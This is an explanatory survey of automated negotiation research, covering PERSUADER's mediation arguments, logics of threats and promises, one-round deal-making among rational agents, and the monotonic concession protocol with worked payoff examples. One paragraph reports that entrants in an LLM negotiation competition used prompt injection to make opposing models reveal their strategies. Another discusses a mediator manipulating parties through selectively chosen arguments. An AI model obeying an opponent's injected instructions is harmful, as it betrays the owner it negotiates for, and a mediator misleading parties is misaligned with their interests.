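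Wages also appear in another part of the company's tree, where the company wants them to go up. Better pay makes employees more satisfied, and satisfied employees run the plant more efficiently. If the company refuses a wage settlement, the mediator can therefore warn it that unhappy workers will make production less efficient. Both warnings may be partly true, but the program can find a reason for higher wages when it talks to the company and for lower wages when it talks to the union.

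Sycara-Cyranski treats the warning about layoffs as a way to change how important wages are to the union. Arguably, the warning changes the union's beliefs instead. The union may care about pay and jobs exactly as much as before, and have learned only that demanding more pay would put jobs at risk. Its weight for wages falls only because the model lists wages and jobs as separate issues and leaves out the link between them.

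### Choosing among arguments

From a large number of arguments in labour mediation, Sycara-Cyranski identified six types and put them in a default order of strength.

| Type, from weakest to strongest | Example |
|---|---|
| Universal principle | This wage does not allow a decent standard of living |
| Minor standard | The work is hazardous, so these workers should get more than is usual in the industry |
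| Prevailing practice | Similar companies have agreed to this |
| Counterexample | You accepted the same terms in an earlier contract |
| Self-interest | Seniority rules will reduce your labour turnover |
| Threat | The workers will strike |

The ranking of arguments can change with the party being persuaded. Appeals to principle are usually weak, but they work better on a company that cares about its public image. Sycara-Cyranski supports the ranking with reasons and some psychological research on consistency, but gives no measurements of how often each type of argument succeeded.

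The program stores each argument as a small plan with conditions for its use. In the Yellow-Jackets dispute, the argument that seniority makes a plant more efficient is of the self-interest type, is meant to change the weight of the seniority issue, and has a strength of 0.7. The program checks whether the argument fits by comparing it with its information about the company's goals and the economic background, which includes a recession and the fact that most textile contracts contain seniority rules. When the company answers that it would lose key junior employees, the program adds this concern to its model of the company and tests its arguments again. A failed argument can therefore be useful, because the reply may correct a mistaken weight. Sycara-Cyranski left open how a program should assemble the background information.

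### Why argue before changing the contract

The figures above show why Sycara had the program argue first. The union lost 6 points when subcontracting was extended to 14 weeks, but it loses none if an argument wins over the company.

Kolodner describes a different order, in which the mediator's first proposals bring out constraints that the parties had not mentioned, and the mediator revises the contract to fit them. The mediator starts to argue only when it understands the problem and has built the best available contract.

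Kolodner's order has some merit. A refusal often means that the mediator has missed something, and a small repair may then help one side a great deal while hurting the other little. A mediator who argues first might persuade the company to accept a clause that endangers its key employees, when the union would have agreed to exempt them. Arguing first makes more sense when the mediator already knows the parties well, or when any change would upset a delicate balance between them.

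### Where the weights come from

The weights in PERSUADER's goal trees start as estimates. When a party refuses a contract, the program asks that party how important the disputed terms are, so the party supplies some of the numbers the program uses to decide whether the objection succeeds.

This gives it a reason to exaggerate. In the invented dispute, cutting the wage increase from 5% to 3% failed the test because the company gained 8 points and the union lost 14. If the company claimed that its weight for wages was 0.8 instead of its true 0.4, its apparent gain would be 16 and the repair would pass, even though the true total would fall by 6. If the union exaggerated too, the program would be comparing two sets of false numbers.

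Sycara offers no rule that would make truthful reporting each party's best strategy. A mediator could catch some lies by comparing a party's claims with its past contracts, since a company that readily conceded on wages last time probably does not give them a weight of 0.8. This would not help much with a new party or one whose circumstances had changed.

### What limits the mediator

The program chooses arguments for their persuasive power. It draws them from its goal trees and its memory of contracts rather than inventing them, but an argument can mislead without containing a false statement. For example, a mediator who knows of three unions that settled for 4% and five that got 7% can mention only the first three.

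The parties would have trouble noticing this because PERSUADER negotiates with each of them separately. A union that hears a warning about layoffs cannot ask the company whether it plans any. Sycara's *Problem Restructuring in Negotiation* refers in its abstract to "manipulating the parties' utility estimates".

Some of the arguments that Sycara-Cyranski discusses would trouble many human mediators. In one example, workers at a food-processing company threaten to leak news of health violations at the plant. The mediator has to convince the company that the workers will carry out the threat, and that similar tactics have damaged stubborn companies before. The model of each party also includes the career goals of its negotiator. A mediator could use that information to win over a union's negotiator with a deal that is good for the negotiator's career but bad for the members.

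It is also unclear whether to judge a settlement by a party's utilities before or after persuasion. The union in the earlier example valued the contract at 49 before the mediator's argument and 58 afterwards. The later figure is the better guide if the union learned something true from the argument about the risk to its members' jobs, but if the argument was misleading, the union signed a contract it had good reason to refuse. In both cases, the program records the same change in weights followed by acceptance.

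### Does the process converge?

In *Resolving Goal Conflicts via Negotiation*, Sycara describes persuasive arguments as a way to change the agents' utilities "so that convergence to an acceptable compromise can be achieved". This states the purpose of the arguments but does not prove that they succeed. PERSUADER gives up after a set number of proposals, which would be unnecessary if it were certain to reach an agreement.

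Persuasion removes the one assurance that the repair test provides, which is that repairs never lead back to an earlier contract. This holds while the utilities are fixed, because each repair raises the total. Once an argument has changed a party's weights, the old and new totals are no longer comparable. The program could repair a contract to suit the company, persuade the union that subcontracting matters more than it had thought, and then find that undoing the repair passes the test.

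With the figures above, the company gains 12 from the four extra weeks and the union loses 6. If the union's weight for subcontracting then rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the union would gain 14 from removing those weeks, and the company would lose 12. If the union now refuses the contract, the reversal passes the test, although the program might find in its memory of past impasses that the earlier contract had already failed.

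### Sycara's case against fixed preferences

Sycara accepted this untidiness because fixed utilities seemed to leave out persuasion, which Sycara (1990) claims in *Persuasive Argumentation in Negotiation* "lies at the heart of negotiation". Sycara objects that decision-theoretic models make assumptions about how the parties behave but do not model changes in that behaviour. Programs that only support human negotiators do not model the process either, since they leave the decisions to people.

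In *Argumentation*, Sycara (1989) makes a related criticism of research on cooperating programs. When agents share a goal, each can predict the others with a fixed model of their behavior. Agents with different interests may have no reason to cooperate at first, so one of them has to give the others a reason by changing their plans and goals during the negotiation.

The criticism works well against Nash's model, in which both sides know each other's preferences from the start and have nothing left to explain, but less well against game theory in general. In the late 1960s John Harsanyi had shown how to analyse games in which players lack information about one another. Such a model can include a union that learns that higher wages would lead to job losses, and so changes its beliefs while its underlying preferences stay fixed. Rosenschein and Zlotkin, who also took each agent's goals as fixed,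 could have described many of PERSUADER's arguments the same way.

Sycara added a way to find the arguments. A game theorist can describe how a union should respond to news about layoffs, but someone must first recognize that layoffs are the thing to mention. PERSUADER identifies such arguments by searching the goal trees step by step. Some persuasion is also hard to describe as a change in beliefs. An appeal to a decent standard of living may give a company no new facts, and if it works, the company seems to have changed what it wants.

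### Agents that argue for themselves

PERSUADER argues as an outsider with no stake in the result. *Reaching agreements through argumentation* (Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik, 1998) instead has the parties argue with each other. In its opening example, two self-interested robots are on Mars. The first asks the second to dig for a mineral, and the second refuses. The first can then threaten to break the second's antenna, or promise to help it move its equipment the next day. The second has to consider how much it needs the antenna and whether the first would carry out the threat.

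Kraus and colleagues wrote a formal logic to let programs produce and judge such messages. In it, an agent has beliefs, desires, goals, intentions and preferences. Its desires can conflict, as when it wants both to earn money today and to go on holiday, but its goals are a consistent subset of those desires. Some of its intentions are actions it can perform itself. Others are conditions it wants to be true but cannot bring about alone, so it uses arguments to persuade other agents to act.

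One example is a threat by agent a, which wants to use agent b's printer:

Request( [t₁, Do(b, let use printer)], not [t₁, Do(b, let use printer)] → [t₂, Do(a, break printer)] )

The part before the main comma is the request that b let a use the printer at time t₁. The rest is the accompanying argument that if b does not, a will break the printer at time t₂. A promise can have the same structure, with a reward following if b agrees. The logic also covers several kinds of appeal, including the appeals to self-interest and prevailing practice from Sycara's list.

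The logic represents the content of a statement as the set of possible histories in which the statement is true. An agent's beliefs are a collection of these sets, which need not be complete or even consistent. An agent can believe that it will rain, and that rain will ruin the equipment, without having concluded that the equipment is in danger. In many simpler logics of belief, an agent automatically believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so nobody could persuade it by pointing out a consequence. This logic allows such arguments, which fits the warning about layoffs.

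Kraus and colleagues also assume that agents may lie. In their model, an agent evaluates each message before deciding whether to change its beliefs or intentions. PERSUADER has no comparable check on the reasons parties give for refusing.

The logic does not determine, however, how sceptical the agent should be. Breaking the printer would also stop a from using it, so in a single meeting b has good reason to doubt the threat. If the two meet often, a might break one printer to make its later threats believable. Kraus and colleagues mention that agents can build credibility over repeated encounters, but b's designer must still choose a rule for how much credibility is enough.

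They also built a program based on the logic, the Automated Negotiation Agent. A user creates several copies in a simulation and gives each its desires and beliefs, along with rules for choosing arguments and answering requests. The user can then change the rules and see which arguments help. Their extended example uses the Blocks World, a standard toy problem, much simpler than a labour dispute, in which agents rearrange blocks.

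### Argument between language models

The Automated Negotiation Agent can use only the kinds of argument its designers wrote into its rules. Agents built on large language models can argue about almost anything in ordinary English, so researchers can study their manner as well as their reasons. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun, Ju and colleagues (2025) ran an international competition from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which people wrote instructions for such agents. The agents then bargained with one another in more than 120,000 negotiations across several scenarios. Warm agents reached agreements more often, and dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share of the value.

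These are associations, because the entrants chose their own instructions, and a person who wrote a warm agent may also have prepared it better in other ways. The scenarios also fixed what each outcome was worth, so although the results suggest that manner affects bargaining, they do not show whether an argument can change what an agent wants.

Some entrants used prompt injection, which means writing a message the other model will treat as an instruction, for example to reveal its negotiating strategy. Kraus and colleagues' agents would evaluate such a message before acting on it. A language model receives its owner's instructions and its opponent's messages as text in the same context, and nothing guarantees that it won't obey the opponent's messages.

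## Deals among rational agents: Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1985

PERSUADER tries to change what the parties want, but in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) keep preferences fixed and have each agent bargain for itself. They reduce an encounter to a table of payoffs and ask which agreements a program should offer. The answer depends on what the program assumes about the other agents, and much of the paper is devoted to stating those assumptions exactly.

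### The benevolent agent assumption

Rosenschein and Genesereth complained that nearly everyone in distributed artificial intelligence, the study of programs, or agents, that work together, assumed that the agents had identical or at least compatible goals. They called this the benevolent agent assumption. Such agents share data freely and do the tasks that others ask of them. Smith's contract net depends on this assumption. Michael Georgeff had given agents separate goals, but only ones that did not directly oppose each other, and had studied how to keep the agents from interfering with one another.

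Mohamed and Huhns point out that later researchers used "benevolent" in two senses. For some, a benevolent agent accepts every request for help. For Rosenschein and Genesereth, it has goals that match or do not conflict with those of other agents. A node in the contract net can decline to bid on a task, so it is benevolent only in the second sense.

The paper, which had funding from the American military research agency DARPA, gives the example of driverless vehicles on a battlefield. Vehicles from two battalions, or from two NATO allies, are on the same side but may have different missions. Even enemy vehicles may both gain by avoiding a fight for now. An automated secretary that arranges a meeting has to represent its owner's wishes to another owner's secretary. The assumption can cause trouble even when the agents share one goal. Robots building a space station may run low on fuel or have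 to deal with drifting objects, and robots with different jobs will then interfere with each other in ways that nobody could fully predict.

Game theorists had studied conflicts like these for decades. In *Early Research in Multiagent Systems at Hebrew University*, Rosenschein describes the 1985 paper as the first AI research to analyse interactions between agents with game-theoretic methods. But Rosenschein and Genesereth found game theorists too casual about what "rational" meant. Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer, for instance, had assumed that common sense would lead players to choose an outcome that is plainly best for both. A programmer has to know exactly what the program must assume to reach that outcome.

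### Cooperation without communication

The difficulty shows up in a very easy game. Two agents each choose move A or move B without seeing the other's choice.

| | Column agent plays A | Column agent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row agent plays A** | 7/7 | 4/4 |
| **Row agent plays B** | 5/5 | 6/6 |

The row agent's payoff comes before the slash. Pairs of moves follow the same order, so A/B means the row agent plays A and the column agent plays B.

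Both agents should obviously play A, but neither move is always better for the row agent, because A gives it 7 or 4 and B gives it 5 or 6, depending on what the column agent does. Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein (1986) looked for assumptions that would settle such games in *Cooperation Without Communication* and a companion report on the prisoner's dilemma, both of which had circulated at Stanford in 1984. One assumption was that the other agent will respond rationally to whatever move you make, which is odd because it cannot see your move. Under this assumption, the row agent expects 7 from A and 6 from B, so it plays A.

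Even with such assumptions, the three researchers could not handle a game with two equally good plans. They also could not prove that rational agents will avoid an outcome when another would be better for all of them. Rosenschein and Genesereth traced both failures to the lack of communication.

### How the agents make a deal

In the 1985 model, each agent chooses a backup move and an offer group, which is the set of joint moves it would accept. A joint move specifies what every agent does. The procedure has one round:

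1. All the agents reveal their backup moves and offer groups at the same time.
2. Any joint moves that appear in every offer group form the deal.
3. If the deal contains several joint moves, a fair arbiter picks one and tells everyone.
4. Each agent must carry out its part. If the offer groups do not overlap, the agents carry out their backup moves.

A rational offer group has a minimum payoff. An agent that would accept an outcome worth 3 to it must also accept every other outcome worth 3 or more.

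### What an agent can safely offer

The payoff p(i, d) is what agent i receives from the joint move d. The set pay(i, m, O) contains the payoffs agent i might receive if it chooses backup move m and offer group O. An agent that offers nothing has the empty offer group, ∅. An offer group is irrational if, for some backup move, every payoff it might lead to is worse than every payoff another offer group might lead to.

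Rosenschein and Genesereth prove that an agent can always offer its best outcome, b. For every backup move m,

pay(i, m, {b}) ≥ pay(i, m, ∅).

If the others accept b, the agent gets its highest payoff. If they don't, it plays the backup move it would have played anyway. The agent doesn't need to assume anything about the others' offers, which may even be random.

It also need not offer anything that is no better than what it can get without a deal. Suppose d is not the agent's best outcome, and for some move m

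p(i, d) ≤ pay(i, m, ∅).

Then the agent has a rational offer group without d. This time it must assume that the others have fixed their offers in advance, so its own offer cannot affect them. Leaving out d can then only save it from a poor deal. Without this assumption, the agent might have to offer a bad outcome to get its best one, because it could face what the paper calls a perverse opponent, who accepts the agent's best outcome if the agent has also offered a bad one and otherwise accepts nothing.

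The remaining result concerns outcomes that are worse for everyone. If

p(i, d) < p(i, c) for every agent i,

then every agent has a rational offer group without d. Here each agent must assume that the others' offers are both fixed and rational. An opponent who would accept d would also accept c, which is worth more to it, so an agent that drops d can still get c. If the opponent would not accept d, there seems to be no reason to offer it.

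But the proof seems to miss a case. Because an offer group has a minimum payoff, an agent that drops d must also drop everything it values less than d. Suppose c is worth 4 to each agent, d is worth 3 to each, and a third outcome, e, is worth 2 to the row agent and 5 to the column agent. Without a deal, both get nothing. If the column agent insists on e, the row agent must keep d in its offer group, because raising its minimum to exclude d would also exclude e and leave it with nothing. This gap doesn't affect the two games that follow, because neither contains an outcome like e.

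In his Stanford thesis, *Rational interaction*, Rosenschein arranges assumptions about other agents' rationality in a hierarchy and works out what follows when an agent believes a particular level describes the other agents.

### Two equally good plans

Suppose two robots have to carry a beam. Each can go to the left end (A) or the right end (B), and they succeed only if they choose different ends.

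| | Column robot goes left (A) | Column robot goes right (B) |
|---|---|---|
| **Row robot goes left (A)** | 0/0 | 2/2 |
| **Row robot goes right (B)** | 2/2 | 0/0 |

Without communication, a robot has no reason to prefer one end over the other. Two robots running the same program might reason the same way and walk to the same end.

When the robots can make offers, each lists both A/B and B/A, since both plans are worth the maximum of 2. It can leave out A/A and B/B, because no backup move could give it less than 0. The two offer groups are identical, and the arbiter picks one of the two plans. Rosenschein and Genesereth note that much less communication would be enough. The robots could tell each other their names and follow a rule that the robot with the lowest name takes the lowest-ordered action.

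### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent can cooperate (C) or defect (D).

| | Column agent plays C | Column agent plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row agent plays C** | 3/3 | 0/5 |
| **Row agent plays D** | 5/0 | 1/1 |

An agent always does better by defecting. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other agent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. When both agents follow this reasoning, they get 1 each, though both could have had 3.

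The proof that agents who can make deals will cooperate goes through the row agent's possible offers:

1. It offers D/C, its best outcome, worth 5.
2. It leaves out C/D, worth 0, because it can get at least 1 by playing D without a deal.
3. It can leave out D/D, because C/C is better for both agents.
4. That leaves C/C. The column agent will not offer D/C, which would give it 0, so an offer of D/C alone cannot lead to a deal. Adding C/C might, so the row agent offers both.
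5. The column agent reasons in the same way and offers C/D and C/C. The only overlap is C/C, and both agents have to carry it out.

Each agent must know that the other also assumes fixed and rational offers. Step 4 also assumes that a rational column agent's backup move is D, which is why C/C is an improvement for the row agent. If the backup move were C, the row agent would do better to avoid a deal and play D, getting 5 instead of 3. Rosenschein and Genesereth state the result with assumptions about offers alone.

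### What the binding promise does

"With the presence of communication, in fact, there is no dilemma," Rosenschein and Genesereth wrote. But communication would not be enough by itself. If the agents agreed on C/C and then chose their moves freely, each could still raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. The dilemma goes away because the agents have to keep their promises, and this puts them in a different game, in which they choose offers:

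| | Column agent accepts C/C | Column agent holds out for C/D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row agent accepts C/C** | 3/3 | 1/1 |
| **Row agent holds out for D/C** | 1/1 | 1/1 |

Neither agent can now get 5, because the other would have to agree to get 0. Accepting C/C may leave an agent better off and never leaves it worse off. If both agents hold out, neither gains by accepting alone, so holding out is still an equilibrium, but neither has a good reason to do it.

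The result therefore applies only where something can enforce a deal. An army could build its own vehicles to abide by their agreements with one another. But nothing enforces an agreement between two enemy vehicles not to fight, so the model fits least well in the example with the sharpest conflict. Rosenschein still assumed that agreements were binding in his later work with Zlotkin.

### Choosing between unequal deals

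The prisoner's dilemma has only one outcome that both agents prefer to mutual defection. Often agents have several such outcomes and rank them differently, and the three results are of little help. In the carpool from the start of this account, Ann and Ben can save ten minutes between them if either drives the shared trip. Ann's agent offers the deal in which Ben drives, but it may leave out the deal in which Ann drives, because that saves her nothing. If Ben's agent likewise offers only the deal in which Ann drives, the offers do not overlap, and both parents make their own trips as before.

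Rosenschein and Genesereth sketch several extensions for cases like this. One is a composite offer, which joins several joint moves with "and" and which the other agent must match exactly. Ann's and Ben's agents could both offer "Ann drives and Ben drives", and the arbiter would choose one of the two moves at random. They apply this to the "battle of the sexes", a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different plans. Agents who know they will meet a fixed number of times could also treat all the meetings as one large game, so that Ann could drive today in exchange for Ben driving tomorrow.

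Another extension is to assume that the agents are "similar bargainers", who set the same minimum payoff. The paper tries it on this game:

| | Column agent plays A | Column agent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row agent plays A** | 3/3 | 2/2 |
| **Row agent plays B** | 5/0 | 0/5 |

If both agents demand 5, their offers do not overlap. If both accept 2 or more, the arbiter may pick A/B, which is worse for both than A/A. They therefore choose a minimum of 3, which leaves only A/A. But a shared minimum makes sense only if 3 units mean the same thing to both agents, which is the kind of comparison that Nash's fourth condition rules out. Rosenschein and Genesereth acknowledge that utility theory does not ordinarily allow such comparisons.

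The assumption also fails to settle the game of chicken. In the paper's version, one agreement gives both agents 3, and two others give one agent 5 and the other 2. If both accept 2 or more, the arbiter chooses among all three agreements, and each agent averages 3.33, which is better than a certain 3. But an agent that expects the other to accept 2 does better to demand 5, and if both do so, they reach no agreement. Rosenschein and Genesereth compare this to the prisoner's dilemma. It is a serious difficulty for the whole approach, because binding deals stop agents from breaking a deal but not from demanding too much, and the arbiter can't choose an agreement unless their offers overlap.

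### One round and known payoffs

Rosenschein and Genesereth (1993), in *Single-phase agreements among rational agents*, the journal version published eight years later, called the procedure a "one-phase deal-making mechanism". With a single phase, two agents who ask for slightly too much get no deal and no chance to ask for less. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, had already called the 1985 form of negotiation "severely restricted" for this reason. They thought the earlier paper's main point was to show how agents behave differently under different axioms of rationality. They returned to game theory's standard definitions and let the agents make repeated offers and concessions. Kraus and Wilkenfeld (1991), in *The Function of Time in Cooperative Negotiations*, took the same game-theoretic approach and added a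 penalty for delay, but still assumed enforced commitments and fully known preferences.

The 1985 model is also hard to apply when agents know little about one another. An agent needs only its own payoffs to see that it can offer its best outcome and leave out any that are no better than its backup move. But it must also know the other agent's payoffs to recognise an outcome that is worse for everyone or to follow the proof about the prisoner's dilemma. An automated secretary, for example, does not know how much another secretary's owner dislikes morning meetings, and the model has no step for asking.

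## The postmen and the monotonic concession protocol

In 1989 Zlotkin and Rosenschein replaced Rosenschein and Genesereth's single round of offers with a series of rounds in which neither agent may take back a concession. They developed the idea using the example of two postmen.

### Two postmen with letters to exchange

Each postman finds a bag of letters waiting at the post office, addressed to places around the city that are connected by roads of known length. He has to deliver all the letters in his bag and walk back to the post office. His cost is the distance he walks, in metres. Carrying and delivering letters adds nothing to it, since a postman can carry any number of letters and a mailbox can hold any number. The two postmen may exchange letters before setting out.

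An exchange can help the postmen because their routes may overlap. One postman delivering both bags never has to walk farther than the two would in total delivering one each, because he could walk the two routes one after the other. If no exchange is worthwhile, each postman delivers his original bag and is no worse off for having met the other. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore called the setting cooperative, although each postman would prefer the other to do the walking.

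Rosenschein and Zlotkin assumed that each agent maximises its expected utility, knows everything relevant (including the other's letters), and can check whether the other has delivered the letters it agreed to take. They also treated each meeting as independent, so past favours and reputations do not count. They later relaxed the assumption of full knowledge, which gives agents a chance to lie about their letters.

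### Task oriented domains

The postmen are one case of what Zlotkin and Rosenschein later called a task oriented domain. It has three parts:

- a set T of all possible tasks
- a list of agents
- a cost function c, which gives the cost to a single agent of doing any finite set of tasks

An empty set of tasks has no cost, so c(∅) = 0. Adding tasks never lowers the cost, so if Y contains every task in X, then c(X) ≤ c(Y). An encounter gives each agent i its own finite set of tasks, Tᵢ.

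The cost function c is the same for every agent, so no postman walks faster than another. It also doesn't depend on what the other agents are doing. Two firms sharing one van would not fit the definition, because one firm's deliveries would delay the other's. In a task oriented domain, an agent can always do its own tasks alone at a known cost.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein give several other examples. In one, two agents query the same database. One wants the records of all female employees who earn over $50,000, and the other wants those of all female employees with more than three children. Both need a list of female employees, so one can retrieve and share it. In another example, agents send faxes and pay only to connect to each destination, however many faxes they send there. The cost of a set of faxes is therefore the sum of the connection costs. The arithmetic is harder for the postmen,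 who may pass one address on the way to another.

### Pure deals, mixed deals and lotteries for everything

A pure deal (D₁, D₂) gives agent 1 the tasks in D₁ and agent 2 the tasks in D₂, and between them they must cover all the original tasks. An agent's utility is the cost it saves:

utilityᵢ = c(Tᵢ) − c(Dᵢ)

The conflict deal is (T₁, T₂), in which both agents keep their own tasks and save nothing.

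Suppose two agents both have faxes to send to offices a, b and c, where connections cost 1, 2 and 4. Alone, each agent would pay 7. If agent 1 makes calls that cost x, it saves 7 − x, and agent 2 makes the remaining calls and saves x. Depending on which calls agent 1 makes, if any, x can be any whole number from 0 to 7, so there are eight ways to split the calls, with utilities (7, 0), (6, 1) and so on down to (0, 7). All eight are in the negotiation set, but deals in which both agents call the same office are not, because they waste money. Each of the eight saves a total of 7, so one agent can gain only if the other loses.

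The negotiation set always contains at least one pure deal. A search can find one by starting with the conflict deal and repeatedly switching to any deal that is better for one agent and no worse for the other. Because there are finitely many deals, the search must end, and the final deal is individually rational and Pareto optimal.

In a mixed deal, the agents hold a lottery in which they carry out (D₁, D₂) with probability p and otherwise swap roles. An all-or-nothing deal is a mixed deal in which the lottery picks one agent to do every task and the other does none.

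### The protocol

The monotonic concession protocol, in its 1989 form, works as follows:

1. Both agents propose a deal from the negotiation set at the same time.
2. If one agent's proposal is worth at least as much to the other agent as that agent's own proposal, they have an agreement, and they carry out that proposal.
3. If this is true of both proposals, they choose the one with the higher product of utilities and toss a coin if the products are equal. The 1996 article mentions only the coin toss.
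4. If there is no agreement, they go to another round. Each agent either repeats its last proposal or concedes by asking for less. It may never ask for more.
5. If neither concedes, the talks end in the conflict deal.

In every round, at least one agent concedes or the talks end. There are only finitely many pure deals, so the talks must eventually end.

### Who should concede

The protocol allows an agent to concede but does not determine when it should. For that, Zlotkin and Rosenschein used a rule that the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had published in 1930.

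Suppose agent 1 is considering whether to repeat its offer, and p is the probability that agent 2 will refuse to move. If agent 1 stands still, it gets its own offer with probability 1 − p and nothing with probability p. If it gives in, it gets agent 2's offer for certain. Standing still is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × u₁(own offer) ≥ u₁(other's offer),

which means that p can be no higher than

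Risk₁ = (u₁(own offer) − u₁(other's offer)) / u₁(own offer).

An agent's risk is the highest chance of a breakdown that it would accept rather than take the other agent's offer. If agent 1 is asking for 4 and agent 2 is offering it 3, agent 1 has little to gain by holding out, so its risk is only 1/4. If agent 2 is offering it nothing, its risk is 1. An agent whose own offer is worth 0 to it also has a risk of 1, by definition.

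Under Zeuthen's rule, each agent opens with its favourite deal. After that, the agent with the lower risk concedes, and if the risks are equal, both do. A concession should be just large enough that the other agent must make the next one.

The formula follows from maximising expected utility, but comparing the agents requires further assumptions. Agent 1 can work out the highest chance of a refusal it could accept without knowing the actual chance. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) explains that the economist John Harsanyi justified the comparison by adding two postulates, symmetry and monotonicity. Endriss also notes that Harsanyi's calculation ignores the possibility that both agents concede at once. Allowing for this changes the thresholds but not which agent has the lower one.

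In the fax example, the two agents are in the same position, so their risks are always equal and both concede one unit at a time.

| Round | Agent 1's offer | Agent 2's offer | Risk for each agent | Product of each offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7, 0) | (0, 7) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (6, 1) | (1, 6) | 5/6 | 6 |
| 3 | (5, 2) | (2, 5) | 3/5 | 10 |
| 4 | (4, 3) | (3, 4) | 1/4 | 12 |
| 5 | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | Agreement | 12 |

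In round 5, each agent offers what the other demanded in round 4. Both offers are acceptable and their products are equal, so the agents toss a coin between (4, 3) and (3, 4). Each expects to save 3.5.

### Why the offers lead to Nash's solution

Zeuthen's rule compares risks and Nash's bargaining solution maximises a product, but they favour the same deals. Harsanyi (1956) connected the two in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*. Bishop (1964), in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*, credits Harsanyi with restating Zeuthen's theory in modern utility terms and showing that it implies Nash's outcome.

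The key step is short. Write A for agent 1's offer and B for agent 2's. Agent 1 has to concede when its risk is no higher than agent 2's:

1 − u₁(B)/u₁(A) ≤ 1 − u₂(A)/u₂(B)

Subtracting 1 from both sides and multiplying out the fractions gives

u₁(A) × u₂(A) ≤ u₁(B) × u₂(B).

So the agent whose offer has the lower product has to concede. To make the other agent concede next, it needs an offer whose product is at least as high as the other's. The deal with the highest product would always be enough, and since each agent makes the smallest concession that works, neither has a reason to go past it. The offers therefore converge on that deal. When two deals tie for the highest product, as (4, 3) and (3, 4) do, the agents choose between them by a coin toss.

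### The problem with the last step

Zlotkin and Rosenschein wanted a strategy that a designer could announce publicly without letting other designers exploit it. Zeuthen's rule does not meet this requirement when agents negotiate over pure deals. After round 4 of the fax example, each agent can see that one more concession will end the talks, and each would prefer the other to make it.

| | Agent 2 concedes | Agent 2 stands still |
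|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 concedes** | 3.5/3.5 | 3/4 |
| **Agent 1 stands still** | 4/3 | 0/0 |

If agent 2 follows Zeuthen's rule and concedes, agent 1 does better by standing still, getting 4 instead of 3.5. But if both agents reason this way, both get 0. This is the game of chicken, which also caused trouble for Rosenschein and Genesereth's agents.

Standing still earlier does not help in the same way. Suppose agent 2 had repeated (2, 5) in round 4 while agent 1 conceded to (4, 3). Agent 2's risk would then be 2/5 and agent 1's would be 1/2, so agent 2 would have to concede next. If it refused again, agent 1 would stand still too, and the talks would fail.

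Zlotkin and Rosenschein repaired the strategy by having agents choose at random in the last step. If an agent gets L by conceding alone and H when only the other concedes, and the two agents are in the same position, each should concede with probability

2L / (L + H).

In the fax example this probability is 6/7. Against an agent that concedes that often, standing still is worth 4 × 6/7, or about 3.43. Conceding is worth 3.5 × 6/7 + 3 × 1/7, which is the same, so neither agent can gain by changing its own odds. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this the only equilibrium of the last step, but it is unique only among equilibria in which both agents use the same odds. There are also equilibria in which one agent always concedes and the other always stands still, though the designers would have to decide which agent gets the worse role.

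The repair makes the strategy stable but less efficient. There is now a 1/49 chance (about 2%) that neither agent concedes, in which case the talks fail although each could have saved at least 3. That chance is small, but it depends on the size of the last concession.

In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example of the flaw, two postmen each have one letter for the same address. As with Ann and Ben's shared school trip, the only efficient pure deals are for one or the other to go. An agent that concedes alone saves nothing, so L is 0 and the formula gives a probability of 0 that it will concede. Neither agent ever concedes, so both make the trip. Under the original Zeuthen strategy they would have tossed a coin, so here the repair eliminates the entire gain from negotiating.

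Later accounts do not always mention the problem. The lecture slides by Wooldridge and colleagues present the Zeuthen strategy as a Nash equilibrium without adding that this fails for pure deals. In 1996 Zlotkin and Rosenschein, citing the 1989 paper, wrote that for each type of deal the protocol has an equilibrium strategy that leads to the highest product. For pure deals, the strategy in that paper can end in conflict. Endriss says more accurately that a designer using this protocol has to give up either stability or efficiency.

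### Letting the agents offer lotteries

The trouble is the gap between (4, 3) and (3, 4), which the agents can fill if they can propose mixed deals during the negotiation. In the fax example, an all-or-nothing deal with p = 1/2 gives each agent an equal chance of making all three calls while the other makes none. Each expects to pay 3.5 instead of 7, saving 3.5.

Both agents now approach the same pair of utilities, (3.5, 3.5), with no final jump to dispute. Zlotkin and Rosenschein state that the Zeuthen strategy is in equilibrium for mixed deals. A working program would still need a minimum concession size, because the rule requires the smallest sufficient concession and a probability can change by an arbitrarily small amount. That minimum could bring back a very small final step.

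The equal split is no accident of the fax example. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that if two agents choose the mixed deal with the highest product, they always divide the savings equally, provided that doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately. The proof has three steps:

1. No deal in the negotiation set wastes effort. Suppose agents agree on (D₁, D₂) with probability p, and c(D₁) + c(D₂) is more than the cost of one agent doing everything. They could switch to an all-or-nothing deal and set its probability so that agent 1's expected cost stays the same. The total cost would fall, so agent 2 would be better off. The original deal was therefore not Pareto optimal.
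2. Every deal in the negotiation set must then save the same total, S = c(T₁) + c(T₂) − c(T₁ ∪ T₂), where T₁ ∪ T₂ is the combined set of tasks.
3. If agent 1 saves u, agent 2 saves S − u. The product u(S − u) is highest when u = S/2.

An all-or-nothing deal can always produce this split. Agent 1 should do everything with probability

p = (c(T₁ ∪ T₂) + c(T₁) − c(T₂)) / 2c(T₁ ∪ T₂).

In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's encounters, the first postman would walk 6 units alone and the second 4, while a single route of 7 covers all the addresses. The total saving is 3, so each should save 1.5. The first postman therefore walks the whole route with probability 9/14, and otherwise the second walks it. Their expected walks are 4.5 and 2.5, so the first postman, who started with more work, still expects to do more.

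The second postman also risks having to walk 7 units, with probability 5/14, although the original bag required only 4. The deal is individually rational before the lottery, but only a binding agreement stops the loser from backing out afterwards.

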